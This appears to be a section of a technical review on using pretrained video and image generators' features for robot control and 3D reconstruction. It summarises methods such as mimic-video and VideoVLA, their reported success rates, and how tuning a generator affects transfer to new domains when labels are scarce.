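More recent systems use a video generator's prediction of what will happen next. The survey *From Video to Control* (2026) describes two early examples. VidMan freezes a video diffusion model and adds small trainable modules that predict the robot's actions. VPP first adapts a video model such as Stable Video Diffusion, then trains a separate action model on the video model's features.

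Pai, Achenbach and colleagues (2025), in *mimic-video*, adapted the generator Cosmos-Predict2 to robot videos by training small added matrices. They then froze it and used it to control a robot as follows:

1. Give the generator five recent frames and an instruction, with random noise in place of the future frames.
2. Run it once and take the activations from an intermediate layer.
3. Pass these activations and the positions of the robot's joints to a smaller flow-matching model, which generates the next movements.

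The generator usually worked best with the future frames at or near maximum noise, whereas Stable Diffusion worked best with no added noise. The recent frames stay clean, so the noise doesn't hide anything the robot needs to see. Pai and colleagues report that their system needs a tenth as much robot data as a conventional vision-language-action model, which adapts a model trained on images and text to control a robot.

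In another test, real future frames from expert demonstrations replaced the generator's predictions. The robot then succeeded almost every time, even when the generator had not been adapted to robot videos. This shows that the features preserve movement accurately enough to recover the robot's actions. But the real frames already show the arm doing the task, so the test leaves out the hard part, which is predicting a successful future.

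A good prediction doesn't guarantee that the robot will succeed. In two tests of generalisation in *VideoVLA* (2025), people judged that 84.0 and 63.4 percent of the predicted videos showed the task being completed, but the robot succeeded in only 65.2 and 48.6 percent of cases. The paper also reports much lower success when its video model started from random weights instead of CogVideoX's, which is direct evidence that video pretraining helped.

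Predicting video can also help without any pretrained video features. *Future Prediction as Training-Only Video Supervision for Pretrained VLA Policies* (2026) attached a video network with random starting weights to an existing robot policy, π0.5, during training. Across 80 attempts at four real tasks, success rose from 42.5 to 61.25 percent. If the attempts are treated as independent, the improvement could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 34 percentage points. Some of the benefit in other video-based systems may therefore come from training to predict the robot's own videos, and comparing those systems with an ordinary VLA can't separate this from the benefit of pretrained features.

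A method for extracting information from one generator's latent representation is more reliable if it also works on another generator. *Wrist-Camera Video Diffusion as Generalizable Robot Policies* (2026) estimates the movement of a camera on the robot's wrist from a video generator's latent representation and converts it into actions. The researchers retrained the estimator for Wan 2.2's latent representation, then used it with a robot video model built on Wan without adapting it to that model or the robot. The estimator outperformed the video model's own action predictor. The success rates are imprecise, though, because the researchers made only 10 attempts at each of four tasks. A robot that succeeds half the time would score anywhere from 3 to 7 in about 90% of such sets of 10 attempts.

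### New domains and scarce labels

Tuning a generator on images closer to the new task has mixed effects. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, it raised success by 4.9 points on Franka-Kitchen and 3.2 on OVMM, made little difference on Meta-World, and lowered success by 4.4 points on ImageNav. Huang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off with Aether, a version of CogVideoX tuned for 3D tasks using mostly large synthetic scenes. Its point error was 10 percent lower than CogVideoX's on DL3DV's large scenes but 3 percent higher on CO3Dv2's objects.

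Changing all the generator's weights is risky when there are few labelled examples. When Shin and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion's weights directly on Adroit demonstrations, success fell from 58.0 to 9.3 percent. Training only small added matrices gave 60.0 percent. Tuning the whole U-Net worked for Marigold, but the training set had 74,000 images with exact depth labels.

Frozen video features can be especially useful when labels are scarce. Huang and colleagues trained VGGT's reconstruction network from scratch on two relatively small datasets, CO3Dv2 and DL3DV. They compared its usual DINO features, which they also tuned, with frozen features from the video model Wan. Wan's features lowered the point error from 0.476 to 0.289 on objects and from 2.751 to 1.034 on scenes. They did not test whether this advantage holds on the much larger datasets normally used to train such networks.

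These 3D and robot studies use photographs, ordinary video and simulated scenes, so their results don't show how well the features work on medical scans, satellite pictures or microscope images. Li, Kumar and Pathak's diffusion classifiers did well on tissue slides and satellite pictures, but they were trained from scratch on those pictures. To measure transfer, researchers would need to fix the settings of a generator trained on everyday photographs, apply it to tissue slides, and compare it with DINOv2 and with a generator trained on slides. Repeating the comparison with different numbers of labelled slides would show when training on the new domain is worthwhile.
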